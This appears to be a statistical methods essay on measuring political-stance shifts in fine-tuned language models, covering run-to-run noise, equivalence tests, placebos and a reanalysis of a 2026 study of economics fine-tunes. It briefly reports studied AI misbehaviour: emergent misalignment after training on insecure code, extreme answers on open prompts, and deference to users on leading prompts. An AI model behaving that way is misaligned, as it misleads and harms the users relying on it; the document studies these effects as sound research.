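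For the double contrast, the researcher first subtracts each model's apolitical score from its political score and then analyzes the ten differences. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs and a correlation of ρ, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(2(1 − ρ)). With no correlation, the standard error is 0.13 and the 95% interval around 0.4 is 0.09 to 0.71. With a correlation of 0.8, the interval narrows to 0.26 to 0.54. Subtracting the controls makes the estimate more precise only if the correlation is above 0.5, so the researcher should report the net shift as well.

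These intervals apply only to the questions in the battery. To generalize to other political questions, the researcher has to treat the items as a sample too, for example by resampling both runs and items. This usually widens the intervals.

### How much evaluations vary between runs

Fraser and colleagues separated the two sources of noise in a safety evaluation of 440 harmful requests. Across five tests of the same model at a temperature of 0.7, results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for base models. At a temperature of zero, where sampling adds no noise, scores still differed between seeds.

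The largest gap between seeds, 0.09, came from a test at a temperature of 0.7 and so includes both kinds of noise. Fine-tuning on the original data sets still raised harmfulness in every case, so the noise did not hide the main effect, though it could have hidden a smaller one. Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but a researcher with only one seed might have concluded the opposite.

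Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks comparing data sets for teaching models to reason in Greek before they retrained one configuration with three seeds and found how much the results varied between runs. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and the variation between runs was about twice the error from the limited number of test questions. The least accurate run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. One bad run in three looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter, and an average of a few runs is a poor way to account for occasional failures. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek throughout, so the noise depends heavily on what the test measures.

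A single seed can produce a convincing trend. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), error with one seed fell steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the training set grew to 2,600 examples. With three new seeds, the average errors for the four training set sizes were all between 0.0397 and 0.0407, a difference of one test item.

Cognitive biases are closer to political stance because they are tendencies, not abilities. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 of them in models fine-tuned with three seeds each. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the knowledge test MMLU, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much larger with another. Averages over the seeds were more informative, correlating at 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of two publicly released models that had the same starting points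 and similar training data.

None of these studies measured political stance, so a researcher has to estimate the spread on the battery in question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each group to detect a difference Δ with 90% power:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. For σ = 0.15, a difference of 0.2 needs 12 runs per group and a difference of 0.1 needs 48. The formula gives only 2 for a difference of 0.5, but that is too few in practice, because the researcher also has to estimate σ from the runs. Even with five per group, an estimate of 0.15 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.29.

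### Testing whether the controls stayed put

The apolitical items in the example differ by 0.1 between the treated and placebo models. If they vary between runs as much as the political items do, the standard error is again 0.095 and the 95% interval is −0.12 to 0.32. The difference is not significant, but the data are also consistent with an artifact of 0.3, which could account for more than half of the net shift.

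Singh (2026) explains in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* that a non-significant result doesn't show equivalence, because a small enough test can't detect any effect. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) therefore reports, for each null result, the smallest effect the test could have detected with 80% power, which is 2.8 standard errors. Here that is about 0.27.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of stability. The researcher chooses a margin before seeing the data, here ±0.2, and tests two hypotheses. One is that the true difference is −0.2 or lower, and the other is that it is +0.2 or higher. The items count as stable only if the data reject both at the 5% level:

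lower test: (0.1 + 0.2)/0.095 = 3.2, p = 0.007

upper test: (0.2 − 0.1)/0.095 = 1.05, p = 0.16.

The upper test fails, so it is unclear whether the controls moved. The 90% interval leads to the same conclusion. The items pass only if the whole interval lies within the margin, but it runs from −0.08 to 0.28 and extends past the upper limit.

A difference can be detectable and still small enough to pass an equivalence test. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), two models' ratings on a five-point scale differed by 0.115, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% interval, 0.002 to 0.229, excluded zero but lay within the chosen margin of ±0.25. With enough data, even trivial differences become significant, which is why *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), with more than 11,000 paired trials, tested for equivalence rather than for a difference.

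Researchers should justify the margin they choose. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences that mattered for choosing a model were 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. For control items, the margin should be based on the largest artifact researchers would tolerate in the political score. If that is 0.2 and the controls may respond only half as strongly as the political items, the margin on the controls should be 0.1.

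Narrow margins are expensive. If the true difference is zero, the number of runs per group that gives an 80% chance of passing is

n = 2 × ((1.64 + 1.28) × σ/m)²,

where m is the margin. With σ = 0.15, this gives about 10 runs for a margin of 0.2 and about 39 for a margin of 0.1. Singh uses a similar formula to plan the number of test questions, but with 0.84 in place of 1.28. That value allows for an unlucky result on one side only, and when the true difference is zero the estimate can miss on both. The actual chance of passing would be 60%, not 80%.

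A researcher who did not set a margin in advance can still report the narrowest one the data support, which is 0.28 in the example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats such a figure as a bound that excludes larger effects, not as proof of equivalence. If the bound is larger than any margin the researcher could defend, the result is inconclusive.

Equivalent averages don't imply identical answers. Singh examined 1,707 comparisons between compressed language models and their originals. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Reporting the average absolute change per item alongside the average change shows whether the controls were stable or whether changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Some of the absolute change is noise, so the researcher should compare it with the absolute change between two placebo runs.

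### Reading the pattern of results

In the table below, "no change" means a score passed the equivalence test. The numbers are illustrative, and real results can combine several patterns.

| Pattern | Example | Reading | Next check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the political items change | The treated model is 0.5 above the placebo on political items, with no change on apolitical ones | The political content probably changed the stance | Mirrored users, and refusals of political questions |
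| All items change alike | The treated model is 0.5 above the placebo on both sets | The model answers differently in general, and the result is no evidence of a new stance | Opposite statements and other answer formats, to identify the artifact |
| Only agreement bias changes | Agreement with left-wing and right-wing statements rises by 0.5, so b rises by 0.5 and θ stays the same | The model agrees more readily | Raw agreement with apolitical statements |
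| Placebo and treated models change alike | Both move from 2.5 to 3.4 | Fine-tuning, or something the two data sets share, moved the score | A placebo on another subject |
| Scores move to the midpoint and factual accuracy falls | The political score goes from 2.0 to 2.4 and accuracy on five-option questions from 95% to 65% | Random answers on 40% of items would produce both changes | The share of extreme answers, and the position corrected for random answering |
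| The intervals are too wide | The net shift is 0.3, give or take 0.4 | The data can't separate the explanations | More training runs |

The running example falls between the first row and the last. Its net shift is clearly above zero, so the treated data moved the score further right than the placebo data did. But the controls failed the equivalence test, and a general artifact could account for up to about 0.28 of the 0.5 if it affected both sets of items equally. If the true difference on the controls is near zero, six more runs per group would give them a good chance of passing the equivalence test.

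### What to register beforehand

Preregistration should cover the whole calculation as well as the control items. In the example, researchers would register the net shift on political items as the main result and the double contrast as a secondary one. They would also list every item with its keying and apolitical partner, specify whether the analysis uses average scores or log-odds, and give the margin of ±0.2 with the reason for it. None of the 16 published equivalence claims that Singh audited had a numerical margin stated in advance. Singh's registration includes a sentence worth copying: "we will not interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

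The registration should also include the scoring program and the rules for refusals and unusable answers. One model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23% to 57% when Singh changed only the rule for extracting final answers from its text.

The registration should also fix the number of runs per group, their seeds, and the rule for excluding runs. Dropping Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low-scoring run, for example, would have reduced the apparent range from 7.7 points to 0.2, although only its seed and its results distinguished it from the other two. The rule should exclude a run only for a technical fault that can be identified without looking at the political scores, such as a crash or a corrupted file, and it should apply equally to treated and placebo models.

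## One 2026 study read control by control

In July 2026, Graham and colleagues published a study of economics fine-tunes that combines a placebo, apolitical control items, a test without a judge, an outside survey and a check of mathematical ability. Its tables are detailed enough for a reader to recalculate the main results with each control in place, and some of them change a good deal.

### Three versions of 200 answers

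The researchers paired each of 200 economics questions with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer, all in dry academic prose. They checked by keyword search and by hand that the answers kept to economics. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 separately on each set of answers. Each run made four passes over the data with one example per step, for a total of 800 steps.

Graham and colleagues asked the models open questions about other subjects, such as criminal justice, medicine and moral reasoning, to see how far a slant spreads. The whole evaluation had 500 prompts, according to their conference poster. GPT-4.1 itself scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift is a move to the right. The right-leaning model shifted by −0.19 on average and the left-leaning one by +0.17. In a second set of results, from five answers to each question, the average shifts over ten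 subjects were −0.20 and +0.19.

### The balanced placebo moved too

The second set also covers the balanced model, so the last two columns can show net shifts, which are the other two models' shifts minus the balanced model's.

| Subject | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning | Right, net | Left, net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | −0.21 | +0.31 |
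| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | −0.04 | +0.20 | −0.19 | +0.24 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.15 | +0.27 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | −0.04 | +0.21 | −0.14 | +0.25 |
| Moral foundations | −0.15 | −0.03 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.15 | +0.28 |
| Health | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | −0.12 | +0.28 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.06 | +0.19 | −0.15 | +0.25 |
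| Relationships | −0.19 | −0.03 | +0.15 | −0.16 | +0.18 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Average | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 | −0.15 | +0.25 |

The balanced model moved right on all ten subjects, and all ten 95% intervals exclude zero. The right-leaning and left-leaning data look equally influential when measured from the base model, but the left-leaning data have the larger effect when measured from the placebo. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, use this kind of subtraction to define emergent misalignment. They compare a model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, because even secure code makes a model behave somewhat worse.

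The subtraction is fair only if the balanced answers are neutral. Graham and colleagues suspect they aren't, and suggest that balanced economics still has right-wing implications compared with what GPT-4.1 normally writes. Two of their results are evidence against this. With the same content in a chatbot's tone, the balanced model's average shift was −0.015 instead of −0.053. They also put five of the balanced answers in the base model's prompt, without training, and its answers to new economics questions moved by +0.01. Five right-leaning answers moved them by −0.22, almost as far as fine-tuning did, so five examples were enough to convey a slant.

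Hedging is a more likely cause, and it is a risk with any balanced placebo. On new economics questions, the base model scored 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, the exact midpoint. If hedging is the cause, the net columns understate the effect of the right-leaning data and overstate the effect of the left-leaning data, and the true values are closer to the raw ones. The gap of 0.40 between the models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning data does not depend on the placebo.

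### Hobby questions on two scales

The researchers used 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills as apolitical control items, for example whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. The GPT-4.1 fine-tunes' scores on these items barely moved on the political scale. The researchers repeated much of the study on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open-weight model. Its base version averaged 0.505 on the control items, and every fine-tune stayed within 0.015 of that. The researchers concluded that the political shifts are not a generic effect of fine-tuning.

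The same 46 questions gave very different results in another part of the study, where the judge scored the food-safety fine-tunes for credulity from 0 (rigorous) to 1 (credulous). These fine-tunes included models trained on accurate answers, on accurate answers in a wellness magazine's voice, and on pseudoscience.

| Questions | Base model | Shift, accurate | Shift, wellness voice | Shift, pseudoscience |
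| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | 0.10 | −0.06 | +0.49 | +0.88 |
| Hobbies, games and skills | 0.34 | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.59 |

After training on accurate answers, the control items moved more than four times as far as the health questions, which started at 0.10 and had almost no room to fall. A question can therefore barely move on one scale and move a lot on another, so a researcher who reuses control items on a new scale has to test them again.

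The political result is also less reassuring than it looks. A judge asked to place remarks about jigsaws between left and right will put any of them in the middle. The items could still have exposed a judge that reads academic prose as right-wing, since the fine-tuned models presumably write about jigsaws academically too, and that bias is worth ruling out. But hedging and random answering pull scores toward 0.5, where the control scores already were, so neither could have moved them. Counting how often each model called the puzzles relaxing would have made the same answers a more sensitive control.

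### Forced choice, a survey and mathematics

To avoid using a judge, the researchers turned 159 of the questions into choices between a right-coded and a left-coded option, labelled A and B, and asked each question ten times. The right-leaning model picked the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-leaning model 84%. A new preference for one letter can't explain this difference, because it would have moved the two slanted models in the same direction.

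The net shift is larger for the right-leaning data (−0.37) than for the left-leaning data (+0.24), the reverse of the judge's result. Ceiling effects are part of the reason. On criminal justice, the balanced model already chose the left-coded option 95% of the time, so the left-leaning model, at 100%, could hardly differ from it. But the right-leaning data also have the larger shift in log-odds (−1.6 versus +1.3). Which side's data have more influence seems to depend on the test format.

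These results include no figure for GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning, which isn't needed to calculate the net shift but is needed to interpret it. On six questions about preserving identity, the right-leaning model chose the left-coded option 5% of the time, the balanced model 8% and the left-leaning model 63%. GPT-4.1 may already have favored the right-coded options before fine-tuning, or the balanced training may have moved it almost as far as the right-leaning training did.

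The outside survey was OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. The researchers measured how close the model's probabilities for the answer letters were to the answers of Democrats and of Republicans. The score depends on how much probability would have to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the model's distribution into the group's. A score of 1 means the two are identical.

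| Model | Closeness to Democrats | Closeness to Republicans | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.709 | 0.662 | +0.05 |
| Balanced | 0.724 | 0.690 | +0.03 |
| Right-leaning | 0.710 | 0.703 | +0.01 |
| Left-leaning | 0.701 | 0.628 | +0.07 |

Graham and colleagues report the difference, which moves as expected, but the two middle columns are more informative. The right-leaning model is much closer to Republicans than the base model is, but no further from Democrats, which is odd for a simple move to the right. The balanced model moved closer to both parties. Training that makes a model less certain can do this, as Jo's flattened model showed, because a spread-out distribution resembles a divided public. Compared with the balanced model, the right-leaning one is 0.014 further from Democrats and 0.013 closer to Republicans, as expected from a change of stance. The left-leaning model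 moved away from both parties, and its partisan score rose only because it moved further from Republicans than from Democrats.

On GSM8K, a mathematics test, GPT-4.1 scored 94.6% before fine-tuning. All the fine-tunes stayed within 1 percentage point of that score except the one trained on food pseudoscience, which fell by 16.2 points. The political shifts therefore did not come with a general collapse in performance. A mathematics test does not measure changes in hedging or certainty.

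### Leading prompts and open prompts

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts that probe for extreme right-wing views and 85 that probe for extreme left-wing ones. Many are leading. Some, for example, present a contentious claim as common ground. The judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. Eight of the prompts only ask what the model thinks about a social group or issue. The researchers analyzed these separately, collecting 20 answers to each from every model, and the judge classified each answer as extreme or not. In a further test, users described dangerous delusions or plans, and the judge scored how firmly the model pushed back.

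| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts | Open prompts, extreme answers | Pushback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.74 |
| Right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% | 0.82 |
| Balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.74 |
| Left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% | 0.82 |
| Right-leaning, applied | 0.39 | 0.20 | 8% | 0.51 |
| Balanced, applied | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0% | 0.67 |

The "applied" models trained on 62 practical questions about business and finance.

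The right-leaning model scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts, up from 0.09 for the base model. But the balanced model also scored 0.28, so the slant of the data added nothing to the score. The results on the left-wing prompts support this, since the right-leaning model's score rose by 0.20 there, about the same as its 0.19 rise on the right-wing prompts. If the two sets of prompts are treated as opposites, the formulas for reverse-keyed items apply, and they give a general rise of about 0.2 with no change of position. The two sets are only roughly opposite, since nobody matched them for difficulty or wording.

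A rerun of the right-wing prompts with five answers each breaks the tie. Its printed scale runs the other way, with 1 for a safe answer. Turned around, the base model scores 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-leaning model 0.40, and the intervals of the last two do not overlap. The slant then accounts for 0.11 of the rise of 0.26, and whatever the two fine-tunes share for the other 0.15. (The column for political lean in the same table seems to have its labels reversed, because it places the right-leaning model to the left of the base model.)

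On the open prompts, the placebo instead strengthens the finding. The judge rated 28% of the right-leaning model's answers as extreme and none of the balanced model's. The 95% interval is wide, from 7% to 48%, because the rate varied from 0% on two prompts to 70% on another. The left-leaning model had learned to take sides just as firmly but gave extreme answers only 1% of the time, so one-sidedness alone doesn't produce them. Tone matters a great deal, however, since the rate was 2% with the same right-leaning content in a chatbot's tone.

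The comparison between left and right is less secure than the comparison with the placebo. Most of the eight prompts concern ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people or gay marriage, subjects on which extreme right-wing answers are probably more common than extreme left-wing ones. Questions about landlords or billionaires might have drawn extreme answers from the left-leaning model more often.

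The pushback scores serve as a check on agreeableness, although the researchers designed them to measure safety. The right-leaning academic model pushed back more than the base model, so its extreme answers don't come from a general readiness to go along with users. The applied version had the highest right-wing score of any economics model but also the lowest pushback, well below that of its own placebo, so some of its extremity on leading prompts may be deference.

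### Gemma changes the order

On Gemma-3 12B, the judge and the forced choice disagree about which model moved further right.

| Gemma-3 12B | Judge's score | Shift | Left-coded picks | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 0.582 | | 0.386 | |
| Right-leaning | 0.543 | −0.039 | 0.207 | −0.179 |
| Balanced | 0.521 | −0.060 | 0.321 | −0.065 |
| Left-leaning | 0.668 | +0.087 | 0.455 | +0.069 |

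A researcher without a placebo would report that the right-leaning data moved Gemma to the right by a small but significant amount. With the placebo, the judge's scores give a net shift of +0.021, slightly to the left. In forced choice, the net shift is −0.114, clearly to the right.

Hedging explains much of the disagreement. The balanced model's averages on the ten subjects all ended between 0.51 and 0.55, and they shifted most where the base model had been furthest left. On criminal justice, for example, the average fell from 0.65 to 0.55. A forced choice doesn't allow a neutral answer. But hedging can't explain all of the disagreement, because the balanced model also picked fewer left-coded options than the base model, which took it further from an even split.

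The food-safety models, trained only on advice about topics such as bacteria and refrigerators, provide a second, less closely matched placebo. The one trained on accurate answers shifted by −0.032 on the judge's political scale, nearly as far as the right-leaning economics model. In forced choice, the three food-safety models moved right by 0.02 to 0.12, all less than the economics model's 0.18. The evidence that right-leaning economics moved Gemma's politics therefore depends on the forced-choice results. The left-leaning result is better supported, since both placebos moved in the opposite direction on the judge's scale.

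Graham and colleagues also list a fine-tune on a classical-music snob's opinions among those that moved Gemma right, but only the forced choice shows a rightward move. Their judge's figure is +0.013, with an interval that includes zero.

### Prompted examples, diluted data and longer training

Three further experiments on the economics data have no balanced model to compare with across subjects. The right-leaning and left-leaning models can partly replace it, as an opposed pair did in Terry's study of sports teams. Half the gap between the two models estimates the effect of direction, and the average of their shifts estimates the effect they share, provided the two slants are equally strong.

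| Condition | Right-leaning | Left-leaning | Half the gap | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | −0.20 | +0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1, five examples in the prompt | −0.01 | +0.15 | 0.08 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on a half-and-half mixture | −0.02 | +0.10 | 0.06 | +0.04 |
| Gemma, rank 32, 8 passes | −0.02 | +0.06 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| Gemma, rank 64, 4 passes | −0.04 | +0.07 | 0.05 | +0.02 |
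| Gemma, rank 64, 8 passes | −0.04 | +0.09 | 0.06 | +0.02 |

For the few-shot comparison in the second row, the researchers told the base model to keep the examples' style, perspective and values on all topics, and averaged the results over five random draws of examples. Prompting doesn't change GPT-4.1's weights, so the comparison separates the effect of showing it examples from the added effect of fine-tuning. The left-leaning examples produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did, but the right-leaning ones produced almost none of it. The researchers use the difference between fine-tuning and prompting to measure how much fine-tuning amplifies a slant. The difference is about 0.19 on the right and 0.04 on the left.

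The prompt itself may cause that lopsided result. After allowing for prompting's weaker effect, both prompted versions still sit further left than their fine-tuned counterparts would suggest. An instruction to apply its values everywhere could make a left-leaning model hedge less and so move left, whichever examples follow. Testing balanced examples under the same instruction would measure this shift. If it is about 0.07, fine-tuning amplified both slants by a similar amount, from roughly 0.08 to 0.20.

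To test a remedy, the researchers trained the models in the third row on a mixture of the 200 economics questions and answers and 200 ordinary ones about programming, productivity and practical tasks. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the base model on all ten subjects, while the right-leaning model differed significantly on only two. The researchers attribute the asymmetry to GPT-4.1's leftward leaning, which would make a right-wing slant easier to dilute. The opposed pair's results could also mean that the mixture removed about 70% of both slants and the generic data moved both models left by 0.04. Fine-tuning a model on the generic data alone would decide between these explanations, and the researchers already had the data to do it.

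The last three rows vary the adapter's rank and the number of training passes. Larger adapters and longer training went with larger shifts on the judge's scale. This is weak evidence that the effect of the slant grows with the dose, because the side effects of training can grow with it too, and the right-leaning model's shift was never larger than the placebo's at the full setting. Comparing the left- and right-leaning models gives better evidence. Half the gap between them rose from 0.04 to 0.06 while their average stayed at 0.02, so only the part of the shift that depends on the slant's direction grew. Schreiber and Goldstein used a more thorough design, saving each model at several points in training and comparing it with its secure-code counterpart. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned 93% of their task on average before it appeared.

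### East and West

The researchers asked 160 questions about physical directions, 50 times each. The questions covered related words as well as "left" and "right". The base model chose "clockwise" 58.5% of the time, the right-trained models 63% to 66% and the left-trained models 46% to 53%. The rate of choosing "starboard" rose from 47% to between 58% and 62% in the right-trained models, but hardly changed in two of the three left-trained models.

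The words "east" and "west" were the control because neither refers to left or right. All six fine-tunes and the base model chose "east" between 49.7% and 50.3% of the time, which is suspiciously close to 50% even for a null result. If the 160 questions were split evenly among the four pairs of words, each percentage comes from 2,000 answers. Coin flips would then have a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so seven sets would almost never all land within 0.3 points of 50%. The models probably gave nearly the same answer each time they saw a given question, choosing "east" on half the questions and "west" on the other half. In that case, the control could not have detected a mild push toward "east." Reporting the base model's certainty on each question would show whether this happened.

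### What the study lacks

The study has no reverse-keyed agreement items. The forced choice partly compensates, because a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads cannot choose both of two opposed options. The leading prompts are the most vulnerable to this tendency, since many of them invite the model to agree with a claim. Pairing leading prompts that have the same structure but opposite claims would separate the model's tendency to agree from its political position.

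The researchers also ran each of the main fine-tunes only once. They calculated their intervals by resampling the questions, so the intervals leave out variation between runs. Domingues and colleagues, who trained each of their 104 combinations of model and data set once, acknowledge the same limitation in their own intervals.

Results can vary widely between runs in this kind of work. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds each. Only two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code than after secure code with both seeds, and three others were with just one. For Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, that gap between seeds would be 0.11, not far below the right-leaning data's net shift of 0.15. In the sequences of fine-tunes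 in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, none of the reruns showed the original increase when the first model was retrained along with the later ones.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because it was the same in all nine separately trained pairs of models. GPT-4.1 had three pairs for economics and three for music, and Gemma had one for economics and two for music. In each pair, the judge placed the left-coded model further left than the right-coded one. If the order were random and the pairs independent, this would happen one time in 512. Several pairs share training questions, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The consistent direction doesn't show that any single number, such as Gemma's −0.039, is reliable.

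A placebo known to be neutral is the hardest missing control to supply. Besides teaching the model to hedge, the balanced answers may be shorter. In the one example printed in all three versions, the right-leaning answer has nearly 150 words and the balanced one about 110. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason to check answer length across the whole data set. They trained a model on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and to resist the second round of harmful ones. But the safe answers were much longer, and when they matched the lengths, training on the harmful advice affected the model again.

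The workplace data have no placebo. A fine-tune on 50 answers about hiring, pay and office rules, written from a diversity-and-inclusion perspective, moved GPT-4.1 left by 0.15, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did. This is the study's most worrying result in practice, because a company might well train on such answers. To attribute the shift to the answers' perspective, researchers would need a second model trained on equally polished advice of the same length that took no political side.
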